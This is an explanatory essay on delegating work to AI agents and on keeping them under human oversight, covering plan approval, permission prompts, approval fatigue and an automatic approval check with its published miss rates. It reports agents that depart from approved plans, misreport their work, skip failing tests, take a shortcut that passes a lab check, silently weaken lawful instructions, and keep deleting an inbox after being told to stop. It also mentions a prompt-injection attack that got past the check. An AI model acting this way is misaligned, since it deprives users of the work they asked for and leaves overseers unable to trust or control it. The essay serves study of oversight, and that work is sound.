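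Anthropic answers the safety worry by arguing that people can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that people will remain able to intervene, because they think extended use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They argue that developers should give the needs of overseers the same priority as the capability of agents. If they are right, an arrangement that is safe in its first month could become less safe even if the agent doesn't change.

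Under a rule that Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition, a delegator hands over a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece can be verified with an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

The analyst could apply this test to her supplier account. "Reconcile the account" fails, because she can't verify the result without redoing much of it. "List each invoice next to its delivery record" passes, since she can open the records for any line she doubts. So does "flag every pair of invoices for the same amount". She would then see the toner invoices as a flagged pair with two delivery records, and she would decide whether to delete one.

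This partly satisfies both camps, since the agent can do a great deal unaided but only within pieces that someone can check. But every piece can pass while the whole is wrong, for example if nobody included credit notes when dividing up the task. The explanation for the board can't be divided into testable pieces at all, and the framework would give the parts of it that need judgement to a person. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that people can disagree about subjective work even with a precise marking scheme, and that some errors surface long after everyone has accepted the result. Their framework is a proposal, much of it about markets in which agents hire other agents, so it is hard to say how well the rule would work in an office.

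Splitting a task also creates more things to check. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who are asked to verify work too often may start approving requests by habit. They suggest letting routine pieces through and requiring a person's attention, or even a written justification, when uncertainty is high or something unexpected happens.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action when an agent carries out a long chain of them. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Approval requirements can then loosen as the agent demonstrates reliability. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much of a track record is enough and whether success on short tasks is good evidence of reliability on long ones.

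### Reliability over long delegated work

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests what happens when a model edits the same document many times and nobody checks the result. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each document comes with five to ten editing tasks, along with related files the model doesn't need.

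Judging thousands of edits by hand would have been expensive, so the Microsoft researchers paired every instruction with its reverse. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original. A program written for that type of document compares the contents of the result with the original and gives a score, shown here out of 100. For a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while writing 0.2 kg has no effect.

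Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions. Laban and colleagues ran them with 19 models, and counted a critical failure whenever the score fell by at least ten points in one round trip:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
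| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three of the 19 models tested, all leading models in spring 2026, lost or corrupted about 25% of document content on average. The average across all 19 was 50%. Short trials were a poor guide to long ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two interactions, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. This is a problem for anyone who plans to give agents more autonomy once they have done well on small jobs.

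Most of the damage came suddenly, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. A model would get through several round trips almost perfectly and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. These critical failures made up about 80% of the total loss. A user who checked only the first round trip would have found a critical failure in 6.5% of Gemini's runs, but 38.1% had one by the end. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly altered it, which is probably harder to spot because a wrong invoice amount, unlike a missing invoice, doesn't change the number of rows.

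Results also varied by field. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code essentially without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a score of 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 fields. A programmer's good experience with an agent is therefore weak evidence that it will work well for an accountant. Tasks that reorganized a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local changes to the text.

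A user can control some of the conditions. GPT 5.4 ended at 91.4 on the shortest documents and 59.9 on documents about ten times as long. Removing the irrelevant files raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. It would therefore help the analyst to give the agent one supplier's records instead of the whole year's, and to keep an untouched original for comparison. All four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools to run code and edit files did worse than they had without them, by an average of six points, though GPT 5.4 lost only about three.

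The test is harsher than most real work, because people rarely ask for an edit and then its reverse, ten times over, without opening the file. It also used basic tools. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure task completion or user satisfaction, and points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools. These are good reasons not to expect a quarter of every delegated document to be damaged. The point about verification loops also supports checking between steps, which the experiment deliberately left out.

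The scores are also out of date. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so newer models may well do much better, though how much better is unclear. Preserving a document is also only part of being a reliable delegate. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or changed the instruction without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, Gemini 4 Neon in 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol in 12.4%. The 13 models other than the two Claude models had a combined rate of 5.8%.

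These rates come from business drafts, so they can't be carried over to agents working through a long task. Some of the changes may have been improvements. But a softened payment term can read well, and a reviewer who checks only the draft's quality won't notice it. She has to compare the draft with what she asked for.

### What people choose and regret

In their November study *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI before to rate possible uses of an agent. The study covered 45 uses across nine areas of life and work, and each person rated one randomly chosen use from each area. People were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than mental health, physical health or professional ones.

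People who trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money were more willing to automate it. People who thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling were less willing, which gives some support for asking whether a person wants to do the work. Privacy worries differed a lot between areas but were not associated with willingness once the researchers adjusted for other factors. People who wanted the AI to lead also wanted more automation, but those two answers mean nearly the same thing, so the link isn't very informative.

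In their own words, many respondents said they would prefer the AI to do much of the work while a person keeps oversight or the final decision. They were considering imagined situations, and people may choose differently when they have a deadline.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech doing five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students had it find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

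The students trusted the agent least with the email, giving it an average trust rating of 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. It was also the task where they most wanted the agent to ask before acting, with an average of 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the others. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review first.

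Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without permission. A milder form appeared when the agent saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it, which surprised eight students. The idea is useful, but the email also had the lowest success rating, 3.70, so disappointment with the message itself may explain part of the reaction.

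The assignment check had the highest stakes, yet students didn't particularly want the agent to ask permission there. The agent recommended a file but never submitted it, so the student could still open it and decide. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust fell in the email task because the action was irreversible and visible to someone else, but they acknowledge that the tasks differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

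The two studies seem to disagree, since communication was among the things Wheeler's respondents were happiest to delegate. The most likely explanation is that people want help writing a message but also want to decide when it is sent. An agent can give them both if it writes freely and stops before sending, which isn't possible with a single setting for the whole task.

### What EU law asks of an overseer

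For some uses, the law limits the choice. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that matches invoices would usually fall outside it. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so companies will need to check the date in the current text.

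Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where, with some exemptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

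A company could satisfy much of this on paper and still have poor oversight. Tomašev and colleagues warn about the "moral crumple zone", in which a person has no meaningful control over the outcome but is there to take the blame. For example, a reviewer with ten seconds for each decision may be able to stop the agent but have very little chance of knowing when they should.

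## Briefing the agent and agreeing on a plan

Once the analyst has decided to hand over the reconciliation, she might tell the agent, "Reconcile the November supplier invoices with the bank statement and clean up any duplicates." A colleague with a year in the department would know that unpaid invoices are normal and that nobody deletes a row from the register. The agent has only the instruction, the files and what it learned in training, and it fills the gaps with its own judgement.

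### What an instruction leaves out

Some gaps in a brief do more damage than others, and the worst can be hard to see. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions, each written in one complete version and six incomplete ones. In the incomplete versions, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do) were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, for a total of 20,160 runs.

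Agents finished 77.0% of runs when the instructions were complete and only 13.8% when the goal was missing. A user would notice that failure quickly because there would be no result. When the constraints were missing, agents still finished 77.5% of runs, so the work looked just as complete, but they followed the unstated constraints in only 4.7% of runs and in none of the runs they finished.

The agents were marked down for breaking a rule nobody had given them, which may seem unfair, and the researchers had deliberately supplied tools that made breaking it easy. When the instructions stated the constraints, the same agents kept to them in 98.7% of runs. It therefore seems well worth writing a sentence about what the agent may not touch, at least for short tasks like these, which had a five-minute limit. Huang and colleagues advise users to state permitted actions and data first, then the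 result they want, then the inputs. The analyst can't count on the agent to ask about what she leaves out. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that made a final choice without asking for a missing sorting rule.

### Why people leave gaps

People often don't notice how much they know about their own task. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people who had never used an agent try two of three tasks with OpenAI's Operator or another agent, Manus. The three tasks were planning a holiday, making slides and budgeting $2,000 for personal or professional development. One participant said of details that seem obvious to a person, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

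Participants mostly completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy, and rated the agents' usability highly. Shome and colleagues nevertheless identified five barriers:

- Participants didn't know what the agents could do. Some asked for only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Others hesitated to send a request because they couldn't predict how much work it would set off, which the paper calls "prompt gambling".
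- The agents went ahead before participants had reason to trust them. One man complained that the agent hadn't asked whether he wanted a room with one bed or two.
- People wanted different amounts of involvement, but the agents tended to assume that everyone wanted very little. Some participants wanted a say in each slide, while others were happy to leave the outline to the agent.
- Communication took a lot of effort in both directions. Participants struggled to put their preferences about flights into words, then faced logs that scrolled past too fast to read.
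- The agents didn't recognize their own limits. Operator kept trying slide websites it couldn't control, and Manus invented courses that didn't exist.

Operator no longer exists as a separate product, and newer agents probably get stuck less often. People may still have trouble writing down their preferences, though an agent with access to their past work could infer some of them.

### Why an early misreading gets expensive

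Misreading a rule is worse than a copying slip because it damages every row the rule applies to instead of just one. If the agent takes "duplicate" to mean the same supplier and the same amount, it will wrongly treat all separate transactions that match on both as duplicates.

Suppose there are eight such pairs, spread evenly through the 400 invoices. If the analyst checks after 50 invoices, she finds one wrong deletion and corrects the rule. If she checks only at the end, she has to work out which eight deletions were wrong, restore those rows, and correct every supplier balance and payment list that the agent produced from the incomplete data. If the agent has already emailed those balances to suppliers, she has to write to them too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, warns that users may regain control only after the agent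 has begun or completed consequential actions.

This argument rests mostly on how the parts of such work fit together, because there are few direct measurements of repair time. Users' accounts give some idea of what repairs involve.

### The failures users report

Mittal and colleagues built their list of 23 kinds of failure from complaints in eight Reddit communities, many of them about coding. They read posts until they had 15 failures from each community and sorted these 120 posts by hand. They then used GPT-5.1 to search larger samples for kinds they had missed and added six. The model then labeled the whole collection and found 6,623 separate failures. Its labels were usually right when the team checked a sample, but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

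The categories fall into seven groups:

| Kind of failure | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time | 29.0% | An agent made a separate model call for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have worked |
| Departing from instructions or a sensible plan | 26.8% | A user approved a plan, and the agent did something else |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | An agent reported that it had updated 15 files but had left one unchanged |
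| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | A user wanted recommendations, and the agent rewrote the content |
| Poor social judgement | 6.8% | An agent gave wrong answers with complete confidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | An agent revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Passing the check but missing the point | 1.9% | An agent had to make failing tests pass, so it marked them to be skipped |

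The shares were almost unrelated to how many of the 73 surveyed users had experienced each kind of failure (rank correlation 0.03).

The second group matters most for anyone who relies on an approved plan. Users reported 763 cases in which the agent departed from the agreed or expected procedure, but only 117 in which the plan itself was the problem. Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Part of the difference may be because people who accept a bad plan don't recognize it as the cause of later problems. The group's share of reports fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026, so newer agents may be better at following instructions.

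Mittal and colleagues describe repairs but didn't measure how long they took. One survey participant discarded all of the agent's changes and redid a small fix by hand. Another abandoned an overcomplicated change and went back to discussing the design. Both rated the failure as slightly serious or not serious at all and were willing to delegate again, so a failure rated as mild can still involve a good deal of lost work. One Reddit user who watched most of an agent's actions complained that this took several times longer than doing the job alone.

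Changing the instructions was the most common long-term remedy among people who had experienced a failure, making up 36% of the remedies they described.

### What a plan shows before work starts

A plan lets the analyst see how the agent has interpreted her instructions while she can still correct a misreading in one sentence. She can accept the plan, edit it or send it back.

| The plan should state | What she can judge | What stays hidden until execution |
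|---|---|---|
| The goal | Whether this is the result she wants | Whether the agent can produce it |
| The limits on what the agent may change | Whether a limit is missing | Whether the agent keeps to them |
| The sources, and which one to trust if two disagree | Whether these are the right records | Whether the records are complete and readable |
| Any actions she can't undo | Whether to forbid them or require permission | Exactly what the agent would send or pay |
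| The test of success | Whether a wrong result could pass it | Whether the result does pass, and which odd cases turn up |

The test of success is easy to skim. A file with the second toner invoice deleted would pass a plausible test like "The account matches the bank statement."

Limits should also apply if the plan changes, because an agent that finds a file missing halfway through may try another approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems keep limits in place when this happens. For risky or vague tasks, Mittal and colleagues suggest a dry run, in which the agent previews the whole job first. In the invoice task, the preview could list the rows the agent would delete, which would be much more informative than the words "remove duplicates".

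### Experiments on plan approval

People are not very good at telling a sound plan from a flawed one. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people from an online platform do six simulated errands with an agent running GPT-3.5-turbo. Three of the agent's plans were good and three had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and about half of each group could correct the agent's actions as it worked. Every participant said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

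Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted them 87% of the time on average, whether the plans were good or flawed.

Some of this trust was reasonable, because one flawed plan still led to the right result in most cases. But another plan, for buying 10,000 euros and then selling 5,000 dollars, always failed because it put both trades into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it missed a trade. The tutorial had explained how steps worked, but the plan looked sensible to anyone who forgot, and more than 80% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it.

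Editing helped this plan a little, raising the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it made all three good plans worse, lowering their average quality scores from the full 5 points to between 4.3 and 4.8. When asked to set a weekday alarm and move Thursday's to the evening, the agent got it right 89% to 95% of the time with its own plan, but only 75% to 82% of the time when participants could edit the plan.

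Of the 717 tasks with a perfect plan, 235 still ended in a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model in 2025, and current agents would probably carry out good plans far more reliably. They would probably also write fewer bad plans, but that wouldn't make the remaining ones easier to recognize.

One possible remedy is to make people question a plan before they accept it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people and five writing tasks. Each person saw a plan and a draft from GPT-4o, and three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. One group had to name an assumption behind a step, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed.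 A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to continue.

People who named an assumption accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically significant only compared with the "what if" group, not with the people who just clicked a button. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, those who named an assumption were less likely than the button group to judge the work accurately. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the exercise, but these results are too mixed to show that it helps.

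In both experiments, the researchers chose the tasks, so people judged plans for work that wasn't their own. The analyst knows her suppliers, so she can test the plan on cases she remembers. That is probably a better check than asking whether the plan looks sensible.

### Rewriting the invoice brief

Her first brief was "Reconcile the November supplier invoices with the bank statement and clean up any duplicates." An agent could follow every word of this, delete the second toner invoice and report that the account matches. A better version would be:

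> Match every November invoice to an order, a delivery record and, if we have paid it, a line in the bank statement. Work in a copy of the register. Don't delete or change any invoice, and don't email anyone. Unpaid invoices are normal, so mark them as unpaid. If two invoices look alike, find the delivery record for each and list the pair for me to decide. You have finished when the copy lists every invoice in the register as paid, unpaid or unclear. Show me your plan before you start.

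The agent might return this plan:

1. Copy the register and count the invoices.
2. Find the order and delivery record for each invoice.
3. Mark an invoice as paid if the bank statement shows a payment to that supplier for that amount.
4. List invoices with the same supplier and amount, along with their delivery records.
5. Check that the copy contains every invoice and that each has a status.

The analyst tests the plan on the toner invoices and finds a mistake in step 3. The company has made one payment, but it matches the supplier and amount on both invoices, so the agent would mark both as paid. The check in step 5 wouldn't catch this because both invoices would be present and have a status. She adds to the plan that each payment can settle only one invoice, the one identified by the payment reference.

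She still can't tell from the plan whether the agent will read the scanned delivery records correctly, so she has it start with the toner supplier, where she already knows the right answer. She lets it continue only if it reports the second invoice as unpaid.

The longer brief might take her ten minutes instead of one. In the earlier example, where a missed error wastes 600 minutes and a review finds half the errors, each failure wastes an average of 360 minutes. The extra nine minutes save time overall if they reduce the chance of failure by more than 2.5 percentage points, and she can reuse most of the brief in December.

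## Approving, watching and interrupting the agent while it works

Once the plan is agreed, the agent starts opening invoices and filling in its copy of the register. The analyst can still affect the work by answering permission prompts, which hold an action back until she decides, or by letting the agent run while she watches and interrupting it when needed. People tend to move from prompts towards watching as they gain experience. They may have learned where to look, or they may be tired of answering prompts.

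### How a permission prompt works

To delete a file or send an email, the model inside an agent has to write a request to use a tool. The harness checks the request against a set of rules, then carries out the action, refuses it, or shows it to the user and waits. The user can usually allow the action once, refuse it, or turn off prompts for actions of that kind.

Approval prompts give the user control only if they make clear what the user is approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a user who approves a short, routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. It analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files. Uninformative prompts contributed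 to 31 of them, and automatic approval to 80. Some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering one prompt after another. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August, but that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

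These rates don't prove that anyone has stopped reading. If 99 actions in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of prompts. Users also have more to disagree with in a plan than in a request to run a test.

A better method is to plant a dangerous request and count how many people refuse it. Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

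The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers may well be more careful with their own projects. The low stakes don't explain the fall from 17% to 5%, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

People did better in a short test with clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. The 34 people who had to approve every action saw each one described in plain language, and they blocked 59.6% of those seven. They may have welcomed some of the actions they let through, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most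 of them approved.

Another 35 people first set standing rules for when the agent could spend money, send information, delete things and read private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of these actions. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that "ask" is less cautious than it sounds, because people may be paying less attention when the prompt comes.

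Knowing about the risks or reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to help much either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), even after adjustment for how much they used agents. These are self-reports, and approving a familiar command without close review can be reasonable. But an action can do harm that a code review won't reveal, such as exposing a password while reading a file.

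Some systems try to ask for approval less often by learning from what a user has approved before. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only show that the user was tired.

### Replacing routine prompts with an automatic check

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model takes over most of the approving. Anthropic describes a process with several steps:

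1. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without a check.
2. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the checking model. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might talk it into approving. It also doesn't see what the tools return, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions.
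3. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking. Anything it flags gets a slower second look.
4. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

Anthropic has published these error rates for the check:

| What the check had to judge | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | 0.4% false alarms |
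| 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% missed |

The 17% comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases also include only those that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

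The check's low false alarm rate matters as much as its miss rate. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and five are dangerous. With a 0.4% false alarm rate and a 17% miss rate, the check would block about four harmless actions and four of the five dangerous ones. If a person then reviewed those eight, half would be dangerous, compared with one in 200 if the person had to approve every action.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up some proposed code changes doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. The analyst's first brief told the agent to "clean up any duplicates", so a check of this kind could easily make the same mistake and treat the deletion of the second toner invoice as something she had asked for. If the agent edited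 the file directly inside the project folder, the deletion wouldn't reach the check.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August, and in October it announced the same for most of its other apps. Anthropic defends the change partly by reporting that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

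### Simon Willison's reservations

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected in March to relying on a model for protection. A model can give different answers to similar cases, so nobody can be sure what it will let through. He prefers to run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits on which files and network connections they can reach. He also noted that auto mode's default rules let an agent install software packages that a project already lists, so the rules don't protect against a package that someone has tampered with.

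By August, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent evidence on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newer models in auto mode. Later that month, Willison (2026) described a security researcher's report of an attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time.

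The two positions are compatible in practice, since an agent can run in a sandbox and have an automatic check. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommends isolated environments. The sandbox limits the damage from bad actions that the check misses, and the check can stop some bad actions that the sandbox allows. However, somebody has to set up the sandbox and adjust it whenever a task needs something new, which is probably why many people don't use one.

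### What Anthropic's usage data show

The best evidence on how people supervise agents outside experiments comes from Anthropic's February 2026 usage study. It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from other companies' software that runs on Anthropic's models. Claude classified much of the data because privacy rules barred the researchers from reading it.

New Claude Code users let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

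The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons for the two kinds of stop were quite different:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing context or a correction | 32% |
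| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed what they wanted | 5% |

In the data from other companies' software, 87% of tool calls (single actions, such as opening a file) on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex work may come from experienced users, who give the agent more independence.

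An interruption doesn't prove that the user caught an error. Only about a third of interruptions supplied context or a correction. If that share also holds for experienced users, they interrupted for this purpose in roughly three turns out of 100. The study doesn't show how many errors they missed, so we can't calculate a detection rate from it. Interruptions could also rise without any change in vigilance, because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer refuse an action there and have to interrupt instead.

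The comparison between new and experienced users has other problems, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may take on harder work, which needs more input. People who found the agent frustrating may have left long before their 750th session. Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval, so users could only move towards approving less. The data also come from one company's products, which are used mainly for software, where programmers can run code to see whether it works. Lawyers can't test a contract that way, so the results may not apply to their work.

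The agent's questions are also hard to interpret. Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure. But it may ask them at the wrong moments, and product features such as a planning mode could prompt them.

### Two readings of the same habit

Anthropic interprets the shift as a change of method, from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore advises against laws requiring a person to approve every action, which it expects would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

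Mitchell and colleagues, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, don't defend requiring approval for everything either, and they cite approval fatigue as one of the ways current oversight fails. They worry that the person who is supposed to step in gets worse at it, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". That person also has to follow a fast stream of plans, tool calls and results while trying to do their own work.

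They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Companies often train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes later users less likely to look closely. The argument seems plausible, but they present no measurements showing that this has happened.

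Their paper proposes six kinds of remedy:

- **Friction at important moments.** The user records her own view before she sees the agent's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change her mind.
- **Fewer and better decisions.** The agent finishes a sensible unit of work and shows all the changes together, and software checks anything that needs no judgement.
- **Monitoring of the overseer.** An employer looks for reviews that get faster while approvals stay constant, or plants known errors to see whether people catch them.
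- **Training.** People learn to doubt fluent output and notice their own fatigue, and they regularly do the task without AI.
- **Workload.** They take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs in shifts.
- **Role design.** The overseer knows the subject and gains nothing from approving, and the employer drops output targets that punish careful checking.

Much of the support for these remedies comes from research on other kinds of work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tried questions similar to those in the first group on people judging plans, but the results were too mixed to show a benefit. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring the overseers is a form of workplace surveillance.

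The dispute is about whether people who stop approving actions still notice the bad ones. Anthropic's usage data show that they keep interrupting the agent, so they haven't all stopped watching, but they may still miss most of what matters. Planting errors could help settle this. The test with 1,053 people used a planted error to study approving, and the same method would work for watching. Researchers could insert a bad action into a running session and count how many new and experienced users stop it.

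### What to watch for

Watching also requires being able to follow what the agents are doing. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about where US presidents were born. A user can't follow that as it happens, and so can't tell when to press a pause button. Passi and Singh argue that before people can usefully step in, they need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it.

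Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two works aren't independent, but this one adds fieldwork. Passi and Singh followed a computational biology laboratory, where scientists tested agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group. Instead it used one fly to represent the group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the laboratory's test, and the team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

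In another task, an agent had to decide from video when a fly's leg was on the ground. As a first check, the lead researcher used a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong early on. But the plot would still look right if every label were off by one video frame, which could happen when an agent moved data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one.

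Passi and Singh conclude that agent developers should show users a few such cues rather than everything. The idea is reasonable, but it is based on a small number of cases in one laboratory, where the team mostly examined the agents' work afterwards. It still needs testing with people who watch an agent live.

The analyst can choose her own cues. The falling number of mismatches, which reassured her in the first version of her task, was a bad one. Two better cues are the number of invoices in the copy, which should stay at 400, and the total marked as paid, which should never exceed what the bank statement shows. The invoice count would reveal a deleted toner invoice, and the paid total would probably reveal that the agent had marked both toner invoices as paid. Neither would reveal that the agent had credited the payment to the wrong toner invoice.

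### An agent that didn't stop

Yan describes an incident in which an AI safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking her, and continued after she told it to stop.

She had asked for step approval, but only as an instruction to the model, which didn't follow it. If the harness had required permission for deletions, the first deletion would have waited for her answer. She would probably have refused it, since she was expecting a question. She might have been less reliable if she had already answered 39 prompts that afternoon.

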